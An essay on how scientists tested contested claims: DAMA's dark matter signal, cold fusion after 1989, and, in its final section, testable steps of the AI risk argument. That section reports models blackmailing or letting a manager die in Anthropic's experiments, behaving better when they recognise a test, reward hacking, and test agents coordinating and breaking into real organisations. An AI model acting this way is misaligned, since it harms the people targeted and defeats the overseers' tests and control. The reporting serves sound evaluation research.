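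DAMA looked for this yearly change in sodium iodide crystals, which flash when a particle deposits energy in them. The crystals were in the Gran Sasso laboratory, which later housed OPERA. The group reported a hint of the pattern in 1997, using about 100 kg of crystal. After seven years of data, the significance was 6.3 sigma. A larger successor, DAMA/LIBRA, ran with about 250 kg from 2003 to 2024, and the combined significance is now 13.7 sigma, according to *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026). The three physicists work on the experiments that later tested DAMA, but they call the modulation "unequivocal".

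As with OPERA, a large sigma rules out chance as the cause of the signal, but not a systematic error. DAMA argues against an error because the signal has a period of one year, peaks near 2 June, appears in all 25 crystals, and occurs only at low energies and only when a single crystal fires. A dark matter particle should almost never hit two crystals in succession. The group also checked for seasonal changes in temperature, radon, electronic noise and stray particles, and estimated that their effects were at least 100 times too small to produce the signal.

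### Why other materials did not settle it

Other groups soon began looking for dark matter with germanium, xenon and other materials. The xenon detectors became more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA to the standard kind of dark matter particle, but they found none.

The DAMA collaboration could reply that comparing two materials depends on a theory of how fast dark matter moves and how it interacts with each nucleus. An unknown particle might interact with sodium or iodine but hardly at all with xenon. Theorists proposed such models, but these became harder to fit to the data as other experiments improved. In 2007 a Korean experiment called KIMS, which used caesium iodide crystals, ruled out scattering off iodine by particles above a certain mass. Lighter particles, or scattering off sodium, remained possible explanations.

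How strongly a negative result from xenon counted against DAMA's claim therefore depended on how seriously a physicist took these models. By the 2010s, a physicist who thought a particle that favoured sodium was absurd could regard the matter as closed, but one who gave the idea a few per cent chance could not. A test with sodium iodide would avoid this argument, because dark matter should produce the same signal in the same material anywhere on Earth.

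### Two decades to copy a crystal

Sodium iodide detectors work at room temperature and are common in medicine and industry. DAMA's were unusual because they contained extremely little radioactive potassium and lead, whose decays can look like dark matter. The group developed the purification process with a manufacturer, and for years few other groups matched it.

Early attempts did not settle DAMA's claim. A British experiment called NAIAD found strange flashes in its crystals in the late 1990s and traced them to radon decay on the crystals' surfaces. Its final results were still compatible with DAMA's claim. In December 2010 another group lowered 17 kg of crystals, donated by NAIAD, 2,500 m into the ice at the South Pole, but the detector was too small and too contaminated to test the claim. The first crystals for ANAIS-112, a Spanish experiment, arrived only in 2012. COSINE-100 began taking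 data in South Korea in October 2016, and ANAIS-112 in August 2017.

Even then the test needed years of data, because the claimed effect is tiny. DAMA reports a change of about 10 counts per day per tonne of crystal, in each thousand-electronvolt (keV) band of energy. ANAIS-112 has a background of about 3,200 in the same units, so it had to find a seasonal change of about 0.3%. The random error on such a change is roughly:

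error = background rate × √(2 / number of events)

At that rate, ANAIS-112 collected about 3.7 million events between 1 and 6 keV in six years. The formula gives an error of 2.4 counts, close to the 2.5 that the team reported. After one year the error would have been about 6, and DAMA's signal would have been less than two standard errors from zero.

*Three-year annual modulation search with COSINE-100* (Adhikari, Barbosa de Souza and colleagues, 2021) reported an early, inconclusive result: a change of 6.7 ± 4.2 counts. This was consistent with zero, but about twice as likely if DAMA was right as if there was no signal.

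### The results from COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112

The two teams then pooled their data. Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*, first fitted three years of data from both experiments together and got the same answer as when they simply averaged the separate results. They then averaged the full six-year results. The table gives the size of the yearly change in counts per day per tonne per keV:

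| Data | Exposure (kg-years) | 1–6 keV | 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA's claim | up to 2,860 | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| COSINE-100, three years | 173 | 6.7 ± 4.2 | 5.1 ± 4.7 |
| ANAIS-112, six years | 626 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
| Both, six years | 984 | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

COSINE-100's complete data, 358 kg-years, are inconsistent with DAMA's signal at just over 3 sigma, and ANAIS-112's six years of data are inconsistent with it at about 4 sigma. Together they exclude the signal at 4.7 sigma in the wider energy range and 3.5 sigma in the narrower one, both short of the usual five sigma. ANAIS-112 ran until January 2026, and Martinez and colleagues expect its full data alone to have a sensitivity of about five sigma.

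DAMA's main reply is that its crystals may respond differently. A recoiling sodium nucleus gives off less light than an electron with the same energy, a ratio called the quenching factor. DAMA measured 0.30 for sodium in its crystals, while the ANAIS team measured about 0.21 in its own. A 10 keV recoil would look like 3 keV in DAMA's detector and 2.1 keV in ANAIS's, so the signal would appear at different energies in the two experiments.

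This is a new version of the experimenter's regress, since each side can say that the other's crystals are the odd ones. But the ANAIS team could test that explanation. If both measurements are right, DAMA's 2–6 keV range corresponds to about 1.3–4 keV in ANAIS-112. The team found a change of 0.0 ± 2.3 in that range, which excludes DAMA's signal at 4.2 sigma. Differing crystals could still explain the disagreement at the very bottom of DAMA's range, where the matching recoils would be too faint for ANAIS-112 to record. Carlin and colleagues also accept that quenching factors might vary from crystal to crystal.

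DAMA also says that it has investigated every systematic error anyone has proposed. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because the group has not published its data. COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 have put their data online, and other physicists have reanalysed it.

Nobody has found a fault that explains DAMA's signal, as a loose connector explained OPERA's result. One possible cause is DAMA's practice of subtracting the average rate for each year. If the background drifts during a year, the subtraction leaves a sawtooth pattern that can look like a seasonal wave. The COSINE-100 team analyzed its own data in a similar way and produced a false signal about as large as DAMA's, but it peaked at the wrong time of year. To produce a June peak, DAMA's background would have to rise steadily, whereas radioactive contamination normally decays. The dark matter explanation is very probably wrong, but the signal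 remains unexplained.

### What kept physicists interested

Physicists reached a verdict on Weber's claim after about six years, and the strongest test of DAMA's claim came 28 years after its first report. In both cases the cost of the test delayed the answer, but by itself it did not lead physicists to ignore either claim.

One reason is that the rival groups' detectors would be useful even if the claim was false. Most physicists believed that gravitational waves and dark matter existed, and only the claimed detections were in doubt. A group that built a good bar detector could then look for weaker waves. Tyson and Robin Giffard wrote in 1978 that the lack of confirmation of Weber's results showed the need for more sensitive detectors. Similarly, a group with pure sodium iodide can search for kinds of dark matter that DAMA never claimed to see, whereas a laboratory that failed to find N-rays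 had no comparable search to do next.

Weber and DAMA also published specific numbers that rivals could test, and DAMA's signal recurred every year. *Puzzling Excesses in Dark Matter Searches and How to Resolve Them* (2022) still treated it as an open problem. New sodium iodide experiments are under way, including a planned pair in Italy and Australia. A seasonal fault in the apparatus should differ between hemispheres, unlike a dark matter signal.

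The response to Weber's later work suggests that the effort needed to test a claim matters more once the claimant has lost credibility. Other physicists had tested his earlier claim, but nobody answered the detailed defence of it that he published in 1976, which included evidence that his signal did not depend on the threshold. To check the defence, another physicist would probably have had to reanalyse Weber's own data, and his colleagues thought that a waste of time.

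In the 1980s Weber made an even stranger claim, that a sapphire crystal small enough to hold in one hand could detect neutrinos. Several theorists published objections, and four groups tested it over about 20 years. Eric Adelberger found Weber's experiment completely unconvincing, but his group at the University of Washington already ran suitable sensitive balances, and he realised that he could check it "with a modest effort". His group measured a force at least 530 times smaller than Weber had predicted.

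## Cold fusion after 1989

By the autumn of 1989 Fleischmann and Pons had given up their neutron measurements but still stood by their heat measurements. The remaining claim was that some palladium cathodes, perhaps one or two in ten, gave off more heat than electricity and chemistry could supply, under conditions that nobody could fully describe. Two government reviews, a research programme at Google and a round of federal grants have since taken up this weaker claim or later versions of it. None has yet led to an experiment that shows the heat on demand.

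### Ramsey's preamble

The chemist John Huizenga and the physicist Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize, chaired the Energy Department's panel. At its last meeting, on 31 October 1989, Ramsey handed in his resignation but offered to withdraw it if the panel added a preamble he had written to soften the report. According to Huizenga's later account, quoted by Messinger and colleagues, the panel had only three hours left to decide and feared that losing Ramsey would damage the report. It accepted the preamble with small changes.

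Ramsey argued that scientists normally claim a new discovery is consistent and reproducible, so if the experiments are simple, others can confirm or disprove it within a few months. Cold fusion was different because its proponents could attribute any failed experiment to unknown causes and answer any theoretical objection by saying that the right theory had not yet appeared. Ramsey concluded that nobody could yet say categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved.

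He meant this as a concession to cold fusion, but if failed experiments do not count against the claim, no experiment can refute it.

The Energy Research Advisory Board panel recommended against special programmes and research centres but favoured modest support, from existing budgets, for careful experiments by collaborating laboratories. It also noted that fusion of this kind would require "an entirely new nuclear process". In *Reading the ERAB report again*, a sympathetic commentary, the physicist Kowalski (2002) accepted that the early criticism was justified but thought the government should have given the field at least five years before convening an official panel.

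The Energy Department accepted the report in March 1990 but formally left the claim open. In the letter attached to its *Approval of Department's Response to the Energy Research Advisory Board's Report* (1990), James Decker, the acting head of its research office, promised to remain receptive to good proposals "at a modest scale".

Four American and Canadian scientists who later reviewed the Utah experiments found evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had produced it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *REVIEW PANEL FINDS NO PROOF OF COLD FUSION*.

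### A pariah field

About 250 scientists attended a cold fusion conference on Maui in December 1993 and presented more than 150 papers. Goodstein (1994), in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, reported that Pons and Fleischmann were working in a laboratory in Nice that a Toyota subsidiary had built for them, and that Japan's trade ministry had committed $30 million over four years to research that included cold fusion. Despite this funding, other scientists had almost nothing to do with cold fusion, which Goodstein called "a pariah field, cast out by the scientific establishment".

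He thought this isolation made the research worse. Refereed journals almost never printed cold fusion papers, so researchers in the field missed the criticism that other scientists get. They also felt besieged and seldom criticised one another, for fear of helping their opponents. Poor work would then accumulate whether or not the effect was real. So the low quality of many later papers is weak evidence against cold fusion, but it does make their positive results hard to trust.

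Goodstein's friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, an Italian physicist who had reported bursts of neutrons from titanium shavings in 1989, described the Maui results to physicists at the University of Rome. American and Japanese groups had reported that they never saw excess heat when the palladium held less than about 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and nearly always saw it above that ratio. Goodstein wrote that the senior professors listened politely but came away with little except sadness that so good a scientist was still obsessed with the subject.

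The loading threshold deserved more attention because it turned an excuse into a testable prediction. Experimenters could now measure the deuterium in a cathode, and a well-loaded cathode that produced no excess heat would count against the claim. But the test was now harder to run. Palladium in hydrogen gas at normal pressure holds only about 0.7 atoms of hydrogen per atom of metal, and raising the ratio above 0.85 is difficult. Many of the cells laboratories built in 1989 probably never reached that level.

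Michael McKubre, an electrochemist at the research institute SRI International, knew of only one group that had tried to copy the original Utah cell exactly, a French team under Georges Lonchampt. In 1996 the team reported excess heat of up to 5% below 70°C, about 10% between 70 and 99°C, and up to 150% at boiling. Excess heat in an open cell is hardest to measure at boiling, because droplets that escape with the steam can be mistaken for evaporated water.

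The number of people involved in cold fusion declined but never reached zero. The tenth cold fusion conference, in 2003, drew about 150 people. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technology Forecast* (2009) described scientists around the world who had been "quietly investigating" cold fusion for 20 years. According to the essay *Controversy in Chemistry*, the sociologist Bart Simon calls research that continues after most scientists consider it finished "undead science".

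### The 2004 review

Late in 2003 a group of cold fusion researchers asked the Energy Department to look again. Randall Hekman, a businessman in the group, told Physics Today that he knew the Energy Secretary (*DOE Warms to Cold Fusion*, 2004). Decker, who had written the 1990 letter, agreed to a review. Before it began, Allen Bard, a chemist who had served on the 1989 panel, told the magazine that ten times as much heat as before, along with some understanding of it, would be interesting, but that reproducing the old results would not be enough.

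The researchers wrote a summary of their best evidence, and the department sent it to nine scientists. Another nine heard six research groups present their work on 23 August 2004. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) gives their answers to three questions:

| Question | Answers from the 18 reviewers |
|---|---|
| Do the cells produce excess power? | Split about evenly |
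| Is there evidence of nuclear reactions? | About two-thirds found it inconclusive, one found it convincing, the rest were somewhat convinced |
| Should research continue? | Nearly all supported funding for individual, well-designed proposals; none wanted a dedicated programme |

The proponents had written that others could reproduce the heat at will under the right conditions. Most reviewers, including some who accepted that the heat was real, replied that the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade of work, so the field had not made its case by Bard's standard.

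The reviewers also considered helium. If pairs of deuterium nuclei fuse into helium-4 and all their energy becomes heat, every cell with excess heat should contain helium in proportion to that heat. The proponents reported helium in only five of 16 such cells, in amounts close to the background level. Some reviewers suspected that air had leaked in. The suspicion was reasonable, because a cell producing 0.1 watts of excess heat for ten days would make about 2 × 10¹⁶ helium atoms, roughly the number in 170 cubic centimetres of air.

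An airtight cell would have come close to a decisive test if it had produced helium in proportion to its heat and reached several times the concentration found in air. Several reviewers, however, said that more experiments like those of the previous fifteen years were unlikely to add much.

### Google's programme

In 2015 Google began funding a new investigation at several universities. It involved about 30 researchers, who reviewed one another's work and kept the project quiet until they published in *Nature* in 2019. The teams tested three claims that had become prominent since 1989.

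Some groups claimed that nickel powder gave off more than 10% excess heat when heated with lithium aluminium hydride, a compound that releases hydrogen. Researchers testing this claim built calorimeters that worked at up to 1,200°C and 33 times atmospheric pressure. They generally tested each set of conditions in four calorimeters, which gave a 98% chance of detecting a 10% excess. Over 16 months they ran 420 samples and found no excess heat.

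If one sample in a hundred had produced such heat, the chance of seeing none in 420 would have been only about 1.5%. The absence of heat is therefore strong evidence against an effect that appears at random in 1% of samples under the conditions tested, but not against one that needs some condition missing from all 420.

The teams were less able to test the Utah claim itself because they needed palladium loaded with at least 0.875 hydrogen atoms per metal atom, the threshold McKubre's group had given. Nearly all their electrodes in water-based solutions fell short, although one reached 0.96. The teams also found errors in a standard calibration that would make researchers overestimate the loading, and a method based on electrical resistance disagreed with X-ray measurements of the same samples. Some earlier reports of high loading may therefore have been wrong.

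In the third strand, the teams fired pulses of deuterium ions into a palladium wire, following a Los Alamos report of tritium from a similar setup. They detected neutrons from ordinary fusion but no extra tritium.

Google's teams concluded that they had no evidence for cold fusion and that continued scepticism was justified. They added that the 1989 verdict might have been premature, since nobody had convincingly produced the conditions the effect supposedly needed. Messinger and his co-authors object that the teams called their experiments replications without having a complete protocol to copy. That is fair, but if researchers with years, money and sympathy could not work out what to copy, the missing protocol is as much a fault of the claim as of the test.

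### Looking for a reference experiment

ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, held a workshop on cold fusion in October 2021. Its organisers acknowledged that, after more than 30 years, the field still had no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, advised the participants to use closed cells, keep the materials and currents consistent, and report their methods clearly. The 1989 panel had given much the same advice.

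Some proponents think the problem has been solved. Chubb (2010), in *Cold fusion and reproducibility*, wrote that researchers had reproduced the effects and understood why the early attempts had failed. If so, someone should have been able to give ARPA-E instructions for reproducing the effects.

ARPA-E, an agency of the U.S. Department of Energy, announced grants of about $10 million to eight projects in 2023. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, they were the department's first funding for cold fusion in 30 years. ARPA-E wanted one reference experiment that different laboratories could repeat. It preferred measurements of neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles to measurements of heat. It also paid specialist teams at the University of Michigan and Texas Tech University to detect radiation and analyze materials.

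This was a sensible design, since neutrons recorded well above a known background are much harder to explain away than a warm flask. The published results are still limited. Messinger and his two colleagues cite an early report from 2025 as a sign that the programme improved on the field's older radiation measurements. Two of the three belong to an MIT team with one of the grants, as they disclose, so they are not neutral judges. Even they wrote in 2026 that programmes like this one might yet produce an irrefutable reference experiment, which implies that none had done so.

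### Small nuclear effects and usable heat

Recent research supports a modest version of the idea that the metal around deuterium can affect how often it fuses. Electrons in a metal partly cancel the repulsion between nuclei, an effect called electron screening, and this raises fusion rates at low energies. Physicists measured such increases earlier with beams of deuterium ions, and they accept the basic mechanism.

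In August 2025 a University of British Columbia group led by Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the paper on Google's programme, published a different result in *Nature*. The apparatus fires deuterium ions into a palladium target, where some fuse with deuterium already in the metal. An electrochemical cell pushes more deuterium into the target, so the incoming ions have more nuclei to hit. According to the university, one volt loaded as much deuterium as would otherwise take a pressure of 800 atmospheres. The fusion rate rose by 15%, and the preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, gives an uncertainty of two percentage points.

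Nature Asia (2025) reported that the reactor produced about a billionth of a watt of fusion power from 15 watts of electricity. That corresponds to about 1,700 fusions a second. The electrochemistry accounted for roughly 13% of them, or about 0.13 billionths of a watt. Fleischmann and Pons had claimed 1.75 watts of excess heat from one of their rods, about 13 billion times the power attributed to the electrochemistry.

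The two claims also differ in the source of the energy that brings nuclei together. In Berlinguette's reactor an accelerator supplies it, and the nuclei undergo ordinary fusion, which emits the usual neutrons. Even the slowest ions that produced detectable neutrons in Google's programme had about 50,000 times the typical energy of particles at room temperature. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) describes the new method as unlikely to become an energy source.

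Berkeley Lab (2026) offers a licence for a related method that uses alpha particles from a radioactive source to trigger fusion in metal loaded with deuterium. It says the method needs no high voltage and produces 2.45 MeV neutrons and 3 MeV protons, the normal products of deuterium fusion. A licensing page is weaker evidence than a refereed paper, but this claim doesn't require new physics either.

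In 2025, researchers in a European Union project that received €5.7 million reported signs of a new way for two deuterium nuclei to react at very low energy. If other groups confirm it, the reaction could help explain why cold fusion cells emit so little radiation, though it would still have to happen often enough to warm a flask.

Evidence for small effects only slightly raises the probability that the large heat output reported in Utah was real. Messinger and his colleagues accept that screening and similar mechanisms do not explain most of the reported anomalies. A physicist can therefore accept all the refereed work on screening and on Berlinguette's reactor and still think the Utah claim was mistaken.

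### The reputation trap

Huw Price, a philosopher and one of Messinger's co-authors, argues that cold fusion fell into a "reputation trap". Once a subject has a bad reputation, scientists who take it seriously risk damaging their own. Most therefore stay away, no respected scientist reads the new evidence, and the bad reputation persists whatever the evidence shows.

In March 1990 *Nature* printed an opinion piece by its associate editor David Lindley, who asked whether "unrestrained mockery" might have finished off cold fusion sooner. He cited Lord Kelvin and Rutherford as examples of confident dismissal, though Kelvin was wrong about the age of the Sun and Rutherford about atomic energy. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, resigned from the American Physical Society after its journal's reviewers rejected his paper proposing experiments on cold fusion. In 2004 the MIT theorist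 Peter Hagelstein told *Physics Today* that researchers in the field could not get funding or publish their work, and that colleagues did not want to be seen discussing it.

The thesis *Demarcating Science* goes further and argues that critics excluded cold fusion by social and political means because no technical criteria existed in 1989 for proving or disproving it. This is partly right about the heat but wrong about the neutrons, since physicists knew how many to expect and did not find them.

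If the trap is the main reason for disbelief, people who look closely should often change their minds. Some have. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* sent Robert Duncan, a sceptical physicist at the University of Missouri, to a laboratory in Israel, and he left convinced that its excess heat was real. But he was one person and spent only two days with one group's apparatus. The 18 reviewers in 2004 are a better sample. About half accepted the excess power, but most remained unconvinced about nuclear reactions, even though the proponents had picked the evidence. Google's researchers had volunteered to look, which suggests they were more open-minded than average, and they found no evidence of cold fusion.

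So the trap probably explains why few scientists look at cold fusion, but not why most who looked remained unpersuaded. Staying away from the whole field can also be a reasonable way to save time, since a physicist may need weeks of work to tell careful researchers from dubious ones. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True replying to an essay by Price, pointed to Andrea Rossi, whose supposed cold fusion device the science writer Ethan Siegel had rejected.

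### The cost of a wrong rejection

Messinger, Metzler and Price's second argument does not depend on cold fusion being real. It relies on what the philosopher Heather Douglas and others call inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. The worse the harm from one kind of mistake, the stronger the evidence people should demand before they risk making it. Emergency doctors treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one could be fatal. Courts demand strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

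The 1989 panel found no convincing evidence for cold fusion. One view is that it should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against it, because rejecting a real source of cheap, clean energy would be an enormous loss.

The argument is stronger as a case for funding research than for believing the claim. Suppose cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion if real, and a $10 million programme would have a one in ten chance of demonstrating it if it is. The programme is worth its cost if the probability that cold fusion is real exceeds 1 in 10,000, so someone who thinks the claim is almost certainly false could still reasonably fund it. The panel's support for modest experiments was consistent with this reasoning, although the department spent little on them for decades.

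The obvious objection is that a funder can't use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. If she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the effect is real, she should pay for the first programme. If it fails, her estimate falls by only about a tenth, because the programme would probably have failed even if the effect were real. She would pay for 22 programmes, one after another, before her estimate dropped below 1 in 10,000. If proponents instead specified a recipe that would work nine times in ten if the effect were real, she would stop after two failures.

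Vague claims therefore get more chances than precise ones, when they should get fewer. Large stakes are not evidence, because if they were, any claimant could make an idea harder to reject by promising more. Money spent on one long shot is also unavailable for others. Mildred Dresselhaus, a member of the 1989 panel who sympathised with the researchers, told Physics Today that people who feel poor "don't invest in long shots".

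A reasonable compromise is to keep funding cheap tests while asking proponents to state beforehand what loading and materials a test requires and how many failures would change their minds. ARPA-E came close to this when it demanded a reference experiment.

### Was cold fusion premature?

In 1972, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent offered another explanation of neglect. He called a discovery premature if scientists could not connect it to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA carries hereditary traits in bacteria. Most geneticists made little use of it for years because they thought DNA was too simple to hold so much information.

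Goodstein thought cold fusion failed "above all" because its result contradicted prevailing theory. He also objected to the idea that fusing nuclei could pass their energy to the metal as heat. A crystal's fastest response is about a billion times slower than the reaction, so the metal's atoms could not take up the energy in time.

In 1989, though, scientists tested cold fusion within hours, because they could connect it to what they knew well enough to predict neutrons. The claim became premature in Stent's sense, and so likely to be ignored, only after Fleischmann and Pons proposed an unknown process that gave off heat and little else. Without a theory of that process, nobody could work out which conditions should produce the heat, so nobody could design an experiment whose failure would refute the claim.

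Prematurity also fails to explain why physicists accepted copper-oxide superconductors within months, without an agreed theory of how they worked. Laboratories could make the material and measure it whenever they liked. Physicists would probably accept a cold fusion device in the same way if outsiders could buy and test it. Clean Planet, a Japanese company, has been working with the manufacturer Miura since 2021 to develop industrial boilers based on cold fusion, and the Tokyo government awarded it 1 billion yen in 2025. According to Messinger and his colleagues, no one, including Clean Planet, had released a working prototype by 2026.

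## Which AI risk claims can be tested now

Anyone with some palladium and heavy water can at least build a cold fusion cell. The AI risk argument, which holds that advanced AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, is mostly about machines that nobody has built. But some of its steps concern machines that already exist, and researchers can test those. The argument has five steps:

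1. AI systems will match or exceed people at most tasks.
2. Training can give such systems goals that nobody intended.
3. Systems with such goals will deceive people or resist correction.
4. They will do so when they could win, meaning when people could no longer stop them.
5. The outcome would be catastrophic.

The conclusion needs all five steps, so showing that any one of them is false would refute it. Confirming one step does less to settle the question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023) compared people worried about AI with sceptics. The worried group gave an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the sceptics gave 90%. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by then at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If such a catastrophe requires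 such AI, the worried group must have given the other four steps a combined probability of about 23%, and the sceptics about 0.13%. The two groups agreed about step 1 and differed by a factor of about 170 over the rest.

### Benchmarks and the first step

Step 1 is the easiest to test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone with access to a model can usually run one within days. If both sides accept the tasks in advance, the result is close to decisive.

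In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked 169 people, including experts and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, when AI would reach various scores. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. On this question and three about written benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcome a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times higher than the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 in the experts' favour, but this overstates the evidence because the four results share one cause, unexpectedly fast progress.

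Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzle environments that the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score at the launch was 0.5%. The foundation reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra also scored 99.9% that day with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the task. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, while the foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure. Either score refutes a claim that AI systems of this kind cannot solve such puzzles.

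METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the record would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

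*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over, also contains predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same team, judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as predicted. This was a self-assessment, but outsiders can repeat it.

Shrinking gains on a benchmark don't by themselves show that AI progress is slowing, because gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, interpreted them as a sign of slowing progress. He noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a general knowledge test with a maximum score of 100%, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, even though annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

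Benchmark tasks are still shorter and tidier than most jobs. The institute's 2026 panel considered a stricter standard: an AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, with a midpoint estimate of 2050 if that happened. The dispute over step 1 is therefore mostly about when such a system will exist, rather than whether it will.

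Being right about step 1 is also weak evidence of being right overall. When 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, the institute compared people's accuracy with their estimates of existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero.

### Goals nobody intended

To test step 2, researchers can train a model on a narrow task and then look for behaviour that nobody trained. Small groups can do this because adjusting an existing model costs far less than building one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

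The experiment included two control models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. Neither became hostile, so neither the training process nor the faulty code was enough to cause hostility by itself. The apparent intention to trick the user seems to have mattered.

This confirms a weak form of step 2, that training can produce behavior its designers did not ask for. Critics of the AI risk argument accept this. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call flattery of users and reward hacking (earning a good score by cheating) among the most plausible future risks, because current systems already show both. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and so have a commercial interest in the dispute. They partly acknowledge this in their opening line, which mentions critics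 who say their work will destroy the world.

The strong form of step 2 is the claim that a system has stable aims that it would keep in situations unlike its training. Behaviour alone is poor evidence for this, because a model may copy a hostile character from its training text without pursuing any aim. Researchers could settle the question by reading a model's aims from its internal numbers, but they cannot yet do so reliably.

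### Deception and resistance in experiments

Step 3 is also fairly easy to test, since a researcher can write a fictional situation and run a model through it hundreds of times. *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, which Anthropic published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies. Each model handled email for an invented firm and learned that a manager who planned to replace it had a damaging secret. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. No model did so when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict with its assigned goal. In a more extreme version, several models chose to let the manager die.

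An obvious objection is that the scenario was contrived. The researchers presented the model with a motive, a secret and a deadline, and left it few other ways to keep its position. The 96% rate therefore applies to a scenario built to produce blackmail and doesn't measure how often blackmail happens in offices. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use these systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity. Their point is compatible with the experiment, which supports an existence claim by showing that the behaviour occurs under some conditions. But step 3 also requires those conditions to arise in use.

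The second objection is that a model may recognise a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was an evaluation. This suggests that tests can make models look safer than they are. But the researchers did not assign the belief at random, so something else in a run might have influenced both the remark and the blackmail.

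Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly, and the rate of covert rule-breaking across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Mentions of being evaluated also became more common in the model's reasoning. When the researchers altered these mentions, the covert behaviour changed too, so some of the improvement came from the model recognising the test.

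In a test of good conduct, the AI model must not know it is being tested, just as the observer in N-ray experiments had to be unaware of whether the rays were on. Suppose a safe model passes such a test 99% of the time, while an unsafe one misbehaves in 90% of the tests it doesn't recognise and always behaves in those it does. If the unsafe model recognises one test in ten, it passes 19% of the time, and a pass cuts the odds that a model is unsafe about fivefold. If it recognises eight in ten, it passes 82% of the time, and a pass cuts the odds by only about a sixth. Failures are informative in both cases, since a safe model seldom fails.

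The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an early version of the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All the targets were simulated, and the testers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking, so the result is evidence about the model's tendencies but a poor guide to what customers would encounter.

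### Agents that left the exercise

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

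At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in evaluations since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said it had misconfigured the evaluations.

The complaint about contrived scenarios is much weaker here because nobody wrote these events to tempt a model. It still has some force, since the agents were doing hacking exercises, and a model told to break into things may treat a real company as part of the exercise. METR judged that the agents in July were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Their unintended conduct crossed a boundary and involved coordination, so it supports step 3 more than the blackmail scenario does. It was also reward hacking, which Barnett and colleagues already expected.

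Another weakness of incidents as evidence is that they come without a denominator. A laboratory can say that a model misbehaved in 29.2% of runs, but to calculate a similar rate for the break-ins, an outsider would need to know how many evaluations ended without trouble and how many ended with trouble that nobody noticed.

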